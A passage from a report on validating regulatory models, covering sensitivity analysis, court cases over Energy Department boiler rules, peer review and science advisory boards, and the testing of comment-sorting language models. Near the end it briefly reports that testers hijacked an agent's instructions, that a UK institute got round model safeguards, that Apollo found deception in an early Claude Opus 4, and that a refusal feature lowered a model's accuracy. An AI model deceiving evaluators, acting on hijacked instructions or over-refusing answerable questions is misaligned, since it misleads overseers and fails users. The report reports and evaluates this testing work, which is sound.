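|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions 80 g/s | 420 | 670 | 810 | 633 |
| Emissions 100 g/s | 530 | 840 | 1,010 | 793 |
| Emissions 120 g/s | 630 | 1,010 | 1,220 | 953 |
| Average | 527 | 840 | 1,013 | 793 |

Three of the nine are above 1,000. An official who saw only the figure of 840 would not know that the chance of exceeding the limit was one in three.

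With more inputs, the modeller has to make sure the randomly drawn values can occur together. Strong sun and a light wind make the air turbulent, so a program that draws wind speed and spread independently will simulate weather that never occurs. More runs won't fix this. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error in the one-in-three figure would be only about one percentage point, but a wrong assumption about the weather could change the figure by far more.

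### Dividing up the variance

The next step is to work out how much of the variation each input causes. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, as the average squared distance from their mean. The first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of the output's variance that one input explains by itself:

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y|X] is the average of the output Y when the input X stays at one value and everything else varies.

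For the vertical spread, those averages are 527, 840 and 1,013, in the bottom row of the table. Their variance is about 40,600 and the variance of all nine concentrations is about 58,800, so the index is 0.69. The same calculation with the averages in the right-hand column gives 0.29 for emissions. The remaining 0.02 comes from the two inputs acting together.

So if the company could pay for only one better measurement, it should study the spread of the plume. Learning the spread exactly would remove 69 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 29 per cent for emissions. But these shares depend on the ranges the analyst chose. If the company already knew its emissions to within 5 per cent, their share would fall to less than 3 per cent, even with the same formula.

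### What American guidance asks for

EPA's nonbinding *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* recommends both sensitivity and uncertainty analysis. It suggests starting with simple screening and saving the more demanding methods for the inputs that prove important. EPA later produced a training module, *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses* (2015), which is also nonbinding.

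Agencies analyze the costs and benefits of major rules under Circular A-4, instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB replaced the 2003 version in 2023, but *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) also describes the return to the 2003 text.

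Under the 2003 circular, agencies should state the assumptions that matter most and try plausible alternatives. If an alternative turns a net benefit into a net cost, or changes which option looks best, the agency should investigate which assumption is more appropriate. For rules with annual costs or benefits above $1 billion, the circular also requires a formal analysis of uncertainty, as Resources for the Future's *Not a Sure Thing* explains. EPA had been experimenting with such methods since the 1990s and had published principles for Monte Carlo analysis.

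These requirements no longer apply to some repeals. Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes an October 2025 memo from a senior OMB official that drops regulatory analysis for repealing rules the administration considers "facially unlawful". Agencies need not estimate the costs and benefits of these repeals, or the uncertainty in those estimates.

Circular A-4 would apply to a language model that estimated what a major rule would cost small businesses. Little of it applies to a model that sorts comments, because sorting produces no estimate of costs or benefits. With a small change, staff could still make good use of the circular's test for the sorting model, by asking whether another reasonable prompt would have found an objection that could change the rule.

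### Boilers assigned at random

No American court has made sensitivity analysis a general duty. But as more agencies justify rules with benefit-cost analysis, judges often have to decide whether the analysis is reasonable. *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Viscusi and Cecot, 2015) describes this trend and examines 38 such decisions. A dispute about boilers shows how an assumption buried in a Monte Carlo model can get an agency into trouble.

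In 2020 the Department of Energy tightened efficiency standards for the large boilers that heat offices and blocks of flats. It had to show that the savings on fuel would justify the higher purchase price. The department's model assigned a boiler to each building in a sample, first without the new standards and then with them. Midpage (2023), a legal research service, reports that the department ran 10,000 trials.

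The department lacked shipping records for six of the eight categories of boiler, so it used a trade association's list of models instead. If 30 per cent of the models on the list had a certain efficiency, every building, whatever its type, had a 30 per cent chance of getting a boiler with that efficiency.

Gas suppliers and manufacturers objected that people buying something as expensive as a boiler think about fuel bills. Suppose an efficient boiler costs $10,000 extra. Over its life it would save a hospital $30,000 in fuel, but it would save a church heated only on Sundays $4,000. If both buyers compare costs, the hospital already has the efficient boiler and the church has the cheaper one. The new standard then saves the hospital nothing and costs the church a net $6,000.

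If the boilers are assigned by coin toss, the hospital starts with the cheap boiler in half the trials, and in those trials the model shows the standard saving it $20,000. The church also starts with the cheap boiler in half the trials, and in those the model shows it losing $6,000. On average, the standard appears to produce a combined gain of $7,000, and running a million trials would give about the same result.

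In *American Public Gas Association v. DOE* (2022), the D.C. Circuit found it hard to believe that large, sophisticated businesses ignored lifetime costs. It sent the rule back to the Department of Energy, which had a limited time to answer this and other points. The statute was unusually strict, requiring "clear and convincing evidence" that the standards were worthwhile, and the department had not defended its analysis in its brief.

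The department's second attempt failed in July 2023. Hawkins (2023), in *Energy Department's Second Boiler Rule Vacated by D.C. Circuit*, reports that the judges faulted the department for not addressing the effect of another assumption, that buildings need an average of 30 British thermal units of heat per hour for each heated square foot. Running the model with values of 25 and 35 might have shown whether the assumption mattered. The department had also failed to take comments on its new explanation, so the court struck down the rule without ruling on random assignment.

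The argument returned in a case about home furnaces and commercial water heaters. In a reply brief, American Gas Association (2024) and its allies argued that the department had not shown that random assignment reasonably represented market failures. One such failure occurs when a landlord buys a cheap furnace because the tenants pay for the gas. If enough buyers are in that position, random assignment may be closer to the truth than assuming that everyone minimises lifetime costs. In *American Gas Association v. DOE* (2025), the D.C. Circuit rejected all the challengers' arguments, with one judge dissenting, so a rule can survive a challenge even if its model uses random assignment.

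When a critic identifies an assumption that could reverse a model's result, an agency is in a much better position if it has already tested the alternative, as EPA had in *Sierra Club* by rerunning its model with higher oil prices. Courts do not require Sobol indices or any other particular technique.

### Saltelli's criticism

Andrea Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz, who criticised the Stern Review in Issues in Science and Technology, complain that many published sensitivity analyses are perfunctory. Modellers often omit the analysis or vary one input at a time from a baseline, and the baseline is a set of debatable choices.

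The objection gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. If the range of each input is one side of a box, the points in a one-at-a-time analysis all lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With two inputs, the ball is a circle covering 79 per cent of a square. With ten, it fills 0.25 per cent of the box, and the analysis never reaches the corners, where several inputs take extreme values at once. In a 2019 survey of highly cited papers, Saltelli and other colleagues found that 42 per cent failed to explore their inputs properly.

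Saltelli and Funtowicz also propose "sensitivity auditing", a list of seven rules for examining what statistical methods don't cover in models that influence policy. An auditor asks who owns the model and who benefits from it, looks for assumptions that the modellers have stopped noticing, and checks whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty to suit a policy. One warning sign is a result stated more precisely than the evidence supports.

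The most important of the rules concerns framing, and a study of repeated flooding illustrates it. For years, modellers had calculated river flows and the costs and benefits of flood defences without considering whether to store water upstream. The idea emerged only when local people joined the experts. One reason was that the software filled in hollows in the landscape so that all water flowed downhill. With the hollows gone, no choice of rainfall or river width could have revealed the option of storing water in them.

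An audit of this kind has no obvious end, and a modeller's financial interest does not show that the model is wrong. Saltelli and Funtowicz acknowledge that opponents could use an audit as a pretext for delay. They propose developing models openly from the start, which is sensible but won't satisfy an opponent who wants delay. Still, the flood case is hard to dismiss, and a comment-sorting prompt about objections could have the same defect. A farmer might support a rule but mention that its deadline falls during the harvest, and the tool could miss the letter however carefully staff reworded the question about objections.

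### The inputs of a language model

A language model's output depends on the wording of the prompt, the order of its contents, any worked examples, the sampling settings, and the version of the model. An analyst can vary all of these, but it is difficult to decide by how much.

A Sobol index for prompt wording describes the particular wordings that someone collected. A weather station can supply the distribution of wind speeds, but nobody has a record of all the ways an official might have asked whether a letter contains an objection. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade other text, sorts the differences between prompts into six dimensions. One is whether the prompt tells the model "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge". The researchers arrived at the six by inspecting the prompts after generating them, and another team could reasonably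 have produced a different list.

The order and choice of worked examples in a prompt raise the same difficulty. Ten examples can be arranged in more than three million ways, and staff could have picked many others.

Trivial changes to a prompt can affect a language model's accuracy. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation between parts of a question, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points in the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model that is long obsolete.

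Newer models are still sensitive to wording, at least on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of how novel models' outputs are, tested its original prompt and five alternatives. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 on a ten-point scale, depending on the wording. Under a criterion set in advance, two wordings counted as stable if they produced nearly the same ranking of models (a correlation of at least 0.9) and the average model's score differed by no more than one point between them. Across the 15 possible pairs of wordings, the median correlation was 0.75 and the median difference was 1.21 points, so more than half the pairs failed. The effect of wording on sorting letters could be far smaller, because answering yes or no about a letter leaves a model much less freedom than inventing something new.

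Part of the explanation may be how much of the prompt stays the same from one question to the next. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) separates the question from the template, the fixed text around it, and finds that the template has more influence on the scores from which a model calculates each token's probability. For the agency, the template is its instructions and the question is the citizen's letter. A larger effect on those scores doesn't necessarily change the final answer, but it is a reason to test the instructions as carefully as the letters.

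Better prompts can reduce the problem. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and used the results to build a tool that rewrites prompts, adding specialist terms and explicit instructions. The tool reduced the variance in performance by 40.7 per cent without lowering the average. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five models on 120 tasks and estimated how much each could gain from particular kinds of rewording, such as changes in vocabulary or sentence structure. An agency can look for such gains too, provided it measures final accuracy on comments it did not use to choose the wording.

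However, an average can hide a bad prompt. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier research in which even strong models did much worse with the least favourable of several equivalent prompts, and often nobody could predict which prompt that would be. The article also describes a sensitivity measure that counts how often a model's answer changes when someone rephrases the prompt. Staff can calculate it without knowing the right answers, so they could apply it to comments nobody has read.

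### Why rerunning the same prompt is not enough

An official who tests a prompt only by running it several times could miss how much the answers depend on its wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave language models the same genetic data and asked them to select the most important genes. With some prompts, the models chose almost the same genes every time, but a similar prompt produced a different selection.

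The two prompts that the researchers compared most closely differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been following different instructions correctly. An agency can have the same problem. "Does this comment object to the rule?" and "Does this comment identify a problem with the rule?" look interchangeable to an official, but the second also covers a comment from a farmer who supports the rule but dislikes the deadline. Staff should decide which question they mean before they treat differences in the answers as noise.

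Horace He and colleagues found that rounding can change a model's answers even at fixed settings, so reruns reveal some variation. But when a tool answers only yes or no, rounding should matter mainly for letters where the two answers were almost equally probable.

### Twenty wordings, five reruns

An agency can measure both kinds of variation together. Suppose it collects 20 prompts that its officials accept as asking the same question, and runs each prompt five times on the 100,000 comments. It counts the flagged comments in each of the 100 runs and finds an average of 6,800. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 900 across wordings and 150 across reruns of the same wording. The Sobol index for wording is then:

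S = 900² / (900² + 150²) = 810,000 / 832,500 ≈ 0.97

Wording therefore explains about 97 per cent of the variance. The 810,000 is the variance of the 20 averages minus 4,500, a fifth of the rerun variance, because the average for each wording still contains a little rerun noise. With only 20 wordings, the 900 is uncertain. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 680 to 1,310, but wording would explain at least 95 per cent of the variance across that range.

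If the agency had only rerun its own prompt, it would have reported that the count was stable to within about 300 comments (two standard deviations), even though another official's prompt could easily have flagged 1,800 more or fewer.

The standard deviation of 150 across reruns is also too large to be explained by chance affecting each comment separately. In runs that flag about 6,800 comments, that would produce a standard deviation not much above 80. Something must be changing many answers at once. For example, the supplier may have altered its software during the test, in which case the agency has been measuring two versions of the tool.

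The test would require ten million answers, which may cost too much, but a random sample of 5,000 comments would require only 500,000. If staff ask a language model for 20 paraphrases of their own prompt, the paraphrases may be so alike that the tool looks more stable than it is. Officials in different offices could instead write their own versions without seeing the others, and the agency could ask a likely critic to contribute some. Critics may test the prompt anyway, because once the agency has disclosed its method, they need only the public comments and a commercial model.

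The total is less important than which comments each prompt flags, since two prompts could both flag 6,800 and disagree about thousands of them. Staff should therefore count how many of the 20 wordings flag each comment. The result might look like this:

| Wordings that flag the comment | Comments | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| Between 1 and 19 | 9,000 | 450 hours |
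| None | 88,000 | 4,400 hours |

Reading every comment flagged by any wording of the prompt would take 600 hours, compared with 340 for a single wording. For a major rule, the extra 260 hours could be worthwhile, because the agency would no longer depend on one official's choice of words. If that is too much, staff could read a sample of the 9,000 disputed comments to find out whether they contain many real objections.

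### When the model is consistently wrong

The 88,000 comments that no wording flagged are the most stable result in the test, but they could still contain objections, since a program that never flagged anything would be even more stable. If the model treats any letter of fewer than 30 words as a mere expression of opinion, it may do so under all 20 prompts. The boat owner's single line about the cod would then get the same wrong answer in all 100 runs.

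Regulatory models have the same limitation. However much EPA had varied the wind speed and chimney height in its model for MDI, every run would still have treated a solid as a gas. Varying the inputs also couldn't have shown the Nebraska researchers whether their curves suited a valley.

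## Peer review and independent challenge

A chemist could have told EPA that MDI is a solid without running the agency's model. Agencies ask for outside review to reach people who know things the modellers don't and have no stake in the modellers' choices. Public comments provide some of this review, but many commenters have an interest in the outcome, and the best-informed specialists may never comment.

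### What reviewers receive and what the agency owes them

The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), issued in December 2004, contains the basic peer review rules for US agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, some critics of the first draft feared a centralised system inside OMB that politicians or regulated companies could control. After receiving nearly 200 comments, OMB rewrote the draft and left agencies much more discretion.

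The bulletin requires peer review of scientific information, including models, that will clearly and substantially affect important public policies or private decisions. It sets stricter rules for assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or that are novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent.

The agency should write the "charge", the list of questions for the reviewers, before it chooses the reviewers. OMB advises agencies to ask specific technical questions as well as requesting a general opinion. For the plume formula, a good question would be whether curves measured over flat stubble hold in a valley. The agency should not ask how much pollution is acceptable, because that is a policy decision.

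The agency then picks the reviewers or hires an outside body to do so. Under the stricter rules, agency scientists can't serve as reviewers, and the agency should avoid using the same people repeatedly. It must also examine reviewers' financial ties to regulated companies and to the agency. OMB generally sees no problem with a university scientist who won an agency grant in open competition, but is warier of one who works for the agency as a consultant.

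Reviewers must receive enough information about the data, methods and assumptions to understand how the agency reached its conclusions. OMB notes that journal reviewers often get less. The agency can reject the reviewers' advice, but it publishes their report, their names and the charge they were given, along with a written reply explaining whether it agrees, what it will do and why that is enough. If the reviewed work supports a rule, the report also goes into the administrative record.

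The bulletin's many exemptions include urgent health warnings, most permits, and financial information from agencies that deal with banking, so it probably never applied to the Federal Reserve's secret stress-test models. Nobody can sue to enforce it. McGarity and Wagner found that courts rarely require peer review of a model unless a statute does, but seem to expect a better explanation from an agency that rejects neutral experts' advice. An agency that doubts its model therefore has some reason not to seek their advice.

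The bulletin applies to information that an agency distributes to the public, so a language model that only sorts comments for staff needs no peer review. But if a language model extracted results from 400 ozone studies for a published assessment, the assessment's reviewers would need to know how the agency got its numbers. The agency could give them the prompts, the model's answers and the original studies, and ask them to check a sample.

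### Asking for a correction

OMB issued the bulletin partly under the Information Quality Act, a provision Congress passed in 2000. The Act also requires agencies to set up a procedure for affected people to request corrections to information the agencies have published. A company that thinks a model uses the wrong emission rate can file a request without waiting for a rule.

McGarity and Wagner predicted in 2003 that the Data Quality Act would change judicial review very little. The Act gives nobody a separate right to sue. A challenger would still need a final agency action to sue over, and the court would still ask only whether the agency had acted arbitrarily.

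They expected more effect inside the agencies, which would have to answer requests at every stage of a model's development. Most of the early requests to EPA challenged cautious assumptions instead of factual mistakes. McGarity and Wagner thought EPA should reject such requests unless the evidence plainly contradicted the assumption, because how cautious to be is a policy choice, not information.

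Their prediction about the courts has proved fairly accurate. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by salt producers and the US Chamber of Commerce over government statements about salt and blood pressure. It held that the Act gives no one a legal right to accurate information.

The procedure could still help people whose comments a language model has misread. If an agency reports in a published summary that nobody mentioned the cod moving north, a boat owner who did mention it can ask for a correction without hiring a lawyer. The procedure is less useful for challenging the tool itself, because the agency has not published the tool's yes-or-no answers.

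### The review that finished after the rule

Peer review can also become a reason to put off an awkward decision. Disinfecting drinking water with chlorine produces chloroform, which causes cancer in rodents at large doses. EPA normally assumes that such a chemical carries some risk at any dose, so in 1994 it proposed a health goal of zero for chloroform in drinking water.

A panel of experts working under EPA's auspices later concluded that chloroform was unlikely to cause cancer below a certain dose, because it acts by damaging cells and not by altering DNA directly. In March 1998 EPA agreed. The cancer evidence pointed to a goal of 600 parts per billion, with a thousandfold safety margin, and EPA proposed 300 because chloroform can also harm the liver. But in December it set the goal at zero. EPA explained that it wanted its Science Advisory Board to consider the question before the agency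 abandoned a long-held policy, and that the board could not finish before Congress's deadline.

The D.C. Circuit struck down the goal in March 2000. The Safe Drinking Water Act required EPA to use the best available peer-reviewed science (*Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Environmental Law Reporter, 2000). The judges accepted that it might be desirable for EPA to consult the board, but called this "no reason for acting against its own science findings in the meantime". Later evidence might always contradict a finding. The board agreed with the panel in a draft report released on the day of the oral argument, 14 months after the rule.

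McGarity and Wagner suggest that the decision may be an outlier, and it relied on a statute with unusually clear wording. Its reasoning is still persuasive for an agency that has tested its own language model. If staff find that the model misses most objections in scanned letters, an outside review due next year is not a sensible reason to keep using it on those letters.

### Boards that change with the president

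Congress created the Science Advisory Board in 1978 to give EPA independent advice on the science behind its major decisions. On 28 January 2025 EPA dismissed all of the board's members, which left it unable to give that advice. EPA also dismissed everyone on the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises on national air quality limits. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, called the dismissals a "purge". EPA described them as a way to reverse the politicisation of both panels under President Biden.

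EPA named a new board almost 15 months later in *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) reports that 21 of the 37 members come from academia and five from industry. EPA's list includes two employees of the chemical company Chemours and one each from Corteva, Dow and ExxonMobil. The Dow employee and one of the Chemours employees also sit on the board's committee for chemical assessments.

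Industry toxicologists may know more about a chemical than anyone else, and the OMB bulletin allows a reviewer with a conflict of interest if the agency needs that person's expertise, though it suggests disclosing the conflict. The make-up of the air committee is harder to defend on grounds of expertise. Reilly and Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*, report that the new members include no academic researchers, who usually make up most of the committee, although many were nominated. EPA pointed out that it had appointed two members from state air agencies to give the states a stronger voice.

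Both parties have done this. The Biden administration replaced the members of both panels in 2021, after sweeping changes by the first Trump administration. An environmental lawyer notes in Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) that courts have given the air committee's recommendations heavy weight, and that repeated overhauls might lead judges to doubt the panels' objectivity. Judges would have good reason to doubt it, because a panel's approval is weak evidence that a model is sound if the administration that wanted the model also chose the whole panel.

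### Five scientists and a climate report

The Energy Department went further in 2025, when Secretary Chris Wright secretly assembled a group of five researchers who question mainstream climate science to write a report on greenhouse gases. EPA cited their report 22 times when it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026).

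The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that advise the government to have fairly balanced membership, meet in public and open their records. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025. The department replied that the Act did not apply, because the group had only exchanged facts with officials.

In September, Judge William Young (2025) rejected that defence in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The report had urged the government to weigh the risks and benefits of a changing climate against the costs of action, and Young thought denying this was advice "borders on sophistry". But he refused to order the immediate release of the group's records, because the plaintiffs could still use them later to challenge EPA's final decision.

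Young entered judgment on 30 January 2026 and wrote that the violations were "established as a matter of law" (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*, 2026). Records the government had already released under court order indicated that the group had met in secret at least 18 times. Young was satisfied that this disclosure had remedied the harm (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*). He did not stop the department from using the report or keeping it online, and the department said it was pleased.

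He also dismissed EPA from the case, finding no persuasive evidence that it had broken the advisory committee law. But the released emails show that EPA and the Energy Department worked together. An Energy Department official told the group in one email, which the Environmental Defense Fund published, that EPA would wait for the group's work and include it in the rule.

Federal employees had reviewed the report before publication, but the department did not reveal their names until Young ordered it to. Under OMB's stricter rules, the department's own scientists could not have been the peer reviewers, and the public would have learned the reviewers' names along with the reviewers' report. More than 85 scientists later wrote a 459-page critique that no one in government had requested. A separate National Academies report concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

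This unofficial review achieved more than the lawsuit did. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* quotes a footnote in the final rule in which EPA dropped the group's report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". EPA still went ahead with the repeal on other grounds.

### The order on "gold standard science"

President Trump's order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, was supposed to make government science more rigorous. It calls for research that is reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. Agencies must publish the models behind influential scientific information, including the source code, with exceptions such as for confidential business information. They should also avoid highly unlikely and overly cautious assumptions.

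The order's defenders argue that the public has lost trust in science for good reasons. Researchers have failed to reproduce many published findings, and agencies have sometimes relied on worst-case assumptions without admitting it. The order cites a fisheries agency's pessimistic assumptions about how lobster fishing affects right whales, which the D.C. Circuit rejected in 2023.

Thousands of researchers signed an open letter against the order. They object to how it is enforced, though few object to reproducible research itself. Each agency head designates a senior appointee to oversee complaints that staff have broken the rules, and a complaint can lead to corrections or discipline. Because all research is uncertain to some degree, an appointee could use the order to discard any study the administration disliked.

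The critics are right about enforcement. Most of the order's standards resemble what OMB and EPA had recommended for years, and publishing source code would help outsiders check a regulatory model. But the order lets an official chosen by the agency's head settle complaints, whereas the OMB bulletin sends disputed science to people outside the agency. The Energy Department published its climate report two months after the order, so the new standards evidently did not prevent the secretary from choosing every author.

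The source code rule would probably make little difference to commercial language models, because developers would call their code confidential business information.

### A critic with the power to stop a model

Banks use an ongoing form of model review. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance, which excludes language models, calls it "effective challenge". People with the right expertise and enough independence to be objective examine a model critically from its development through its everyday use. They also need enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

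Scientific peer reviewers usually can't require an agency to change its model. Their involvement ends once they have reviewed a draft and written a report, even if the agency changes nothing. A bank's validators stay involved, so they can reassess the model when the housing market turns or a manager wants to use it for credit cards.

They are also on the bank's payroll. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades made from its London office. Early that year the bank's model reviewers had approved a new model that roughly halved the estimated risk of the portfolio. The bank's own 2013 report found that the reviewers had been under pressure to finish and may have overlooked flaws as a result. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made the result half as large as it should have been.

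The guidance acknowledges such conflicts but lets each bank organise its own reviewers, on the grounds that the rigour of a review matters more than the reviewers' place in the organisation. It also accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before anyone has validated it, in which case the bank should limit how it uses the model or monitor it more closely.

An agency could apply both ideas to its comment-sorting tool. It could authorize an official outside the rule-writing office to switch the tool off. Until someone had tested a new version, staff could use it to decide which comments to read first, but not which to leave unread. Because the official would still work for the agency, this would add to outside review, not replace it.

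### Who tests language models

Outsiders already test the most capable language models before release. Some work for governments, mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others work for independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers also hire specialists to attack their models, usually under confidentiality agreements.

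Some of these testers have found serious problems that the developer missed. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse the web and act for its user. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two new security flaws. By combining them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

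The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting dangerous biological information from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

These results depended on OpenAI giving the UK institute unpublished details of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. A tester who can only type prompts, as a customer does, might need much longer to find the same weakness, or might conclude that it wasn't there.

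Testers rarely get much time. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025, and about four with GPT-5 that summer. For GPT-5 it also saw some of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

| | Peer review under OMB's stricter rules | Typical outside test before a model's release |
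|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | The agency, or a body it hires | Usually the developer |
| What they can examine | Key studies, data and methods | The model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning and safeguards |
| Who publishes the findings | The agency, which must also reply | The tester or the developer, often by agreement |
| Who pays | Usually the agency | Taxpayers, donors or the developer |

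METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, and taxpayers fund the government institutes. That removes one conflict of interest, but testers still depend on developers' goodwill, because most of these arrangements are voluntary and a tester who embarrasses a developer may not be invited back. OMB had a similar worry about scientists who repeatedly review for the same agency. The EU's code of practice reduces this dependence somewhat, because developers who sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators for their most capable models. They can skip this if, for example, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

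An agency learns little about its own task from any of this. These testers mostly look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and have no reason to check whether a model identifies a farmer's complaint about a harvest deadline. The agency would have to recruit its own reviewers. It could ask a law professor, a fisheries scientist and someone from an advocacy group to spend a week writing realistic objections that they think the tool will miss. The advocate may be the most useful because they have the strongest reason to make the tool fail.

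### Reviewing the test instead of each version

Scientific review can be much slower than the release of new language models. If a developer replaces its model every four months, a delay like the one over chloroform would outlast three versions. Even a quick review can be out of date by the time a model is released. In 2025 Apollo Research found so much deception in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic released a later version than the one Apollo had tested, and reported that it had largely fixed the problem by then.

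One proposal is to have outsiders review the test procedure and let staff apply it to each new version. For the comment-sorting tool, the reviewers would examine the definition of an objection, how staff chose and labelled the sample, the share of objections the tool must catch, and which changes require a new test. The review could take six months, because the procedure would still apply when the developer released a new model. OMB likewise advises agencies to have a model's design and the choice of data reviewed before they invest in running it.

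Medical device regulation provides a precedent for approving changes in advance. Since 2022, American law has let a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device, including how the manufacturer will test them. If an update stays within the plan, the company doesn't need a new approval. But unlike a device maker, which knows what it has changed, an agency that rents a language model may learn only that the new version is better.

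A new version can score better overall and still fail in new ways. Suppose the old version caught 95 of the 100 objections in the labelled sample and the new one catches 96. The new version may have caught four that the old one missed, but missed three that the old one caught. If all three came from boat owners writing a line or two, the upgrade has helped other commenters at the expense of that group. The procedure should therefore require staff to read every objection that the old version caught and the new one misses, even when the total improves.

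A fixed procedure's larger weakness is that it finds only the failures its reviewers thought of. If the sample contains no letters written with AI help, for instance, successive versions of the tool could pass while mishandling a growing share of real comments. Staff who run the same test repeatedly will also learn, perhaps without meaning to, which prompts do well on it.

Reviewing the procedure is still the better choice for a task like sorting comments, because even a thorough report on a model is no use once people have stopped using that model. This approach is less convincing for a supervisor worried about dangerous abilities, because a new version may have abilities that existing tests don't cover. That supervisor needs people to examine each major release, even if they have only three weeks.

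An agency can reduce the risk by making its approval expire after perhaps two years, and by calling the reviewers back sooner if the tool moves to a new subject or commenters report that it has overlooked them. It could also let an outside body keep some of the labelled comments secret and spend an afternoon running them through each new version. The agency's staff then couldn't adjust their prompt to fit those comments.

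## Explaining why a model produces its output

If reviewers find that a comment-sorting tool misses one-line letters from boat owners, the agency needs to know why before it can work out what else the tool misses. With an older regulatory model, staff can usually find the reason by going through its equations and inputs. Bank supervisors call this assessing a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its intended use. In its April 2026 guidance, which excludes language models, the Federal Reserve advises banks to examine and document the main modelling choices, including those that rest on judgement.

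### Defending a model one part at a time

In an example from McGarity and Wagner, modellers want to predict when fish will die in a river. They might use the river's flow, temperature, nitrogen and algae to estimate chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates how much algae will grow. Another model could then relate the chlorophyll to the number of dead fish.

An ecologist can question any of these steps. Perhaps all the nitrogen samples came from one dry summer, or the relationship between algae and dead fish came from a warmer river. The agency can answer each criticism separately. If the samples were unusual, it can collect more and keep the rest of the model. People can also argue about the plume formula part by part, because one part expresses conservation of mass and another is a measured wind speed.

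Some parts of a model have no direct evidence behind them. McGarity and Wagner point out that agencies often lack good data and fill the gap with untested theory or a policy judgement. For example, agencies commonly assume that a chemical's cancer risk is proportional to the dose. If 100 milligrams a day causes cancer in one extra rat in ten, they would estimate the risk from one milligram a day at one in 1,000. Researchers would need thousands of rats to check that estimate, so agencies choose the assumption mainly because it is cautious.

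An agency can defend this choice if it states the choice openly. Critics can attack the choice without disputing anything else, as the experts who reviewed the chloroform evidence did.

### Billions of numbers with no assigned meaning

A language model has no such list of parts, because nobody designed any of its billions of weights to represent nitrogen or the difference between an objection and an anecdote. If a critic shows that the model undervalues short letters, the agency can't find and replace the weight responsible.

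Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in a model do. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the ambitious hope of reading a network like a computer program, and give two reasons why this is difficult. First, a single neuron, one of the network's small calculating units, may contribute to several unrelated computations. Second, even if researchers separate the concepts, large weights can connect concepts that never occur together in real text. Such connections look important but do nothing useful. Turner and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied the problem in a single-layer model, which is far simpler than anything an agency would use to sort comments.

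Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron in an early image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata blames much of the confusion on flaws in that network's design and on weak research tools. In the last layer of improved versions, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons are easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights, but calls this a working hypothesis.

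If Cammarata is right, interpretability will become much easier. But a decision about one letter may involve thousands of neurons, and even with a description of each, an agency would still have to explain how they combined to produce a "no".

### What researchers can read inside a model

Researchers have explained some narrow behaviours well. In a preliminary experiment described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. They traced the errors to an internal feature associated with refusing requests, which stopped the model from using information about the correct answer. Turning that feature down raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

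The researchers identified a cause, predicted what would happen if they changed it, and made the change, much as an engineer repairs a conventional model. But they were explaining one simple behaviour that they could produce at will, whereas an agency usually starts with a few puzzling errors and doesn't know what they have in common.

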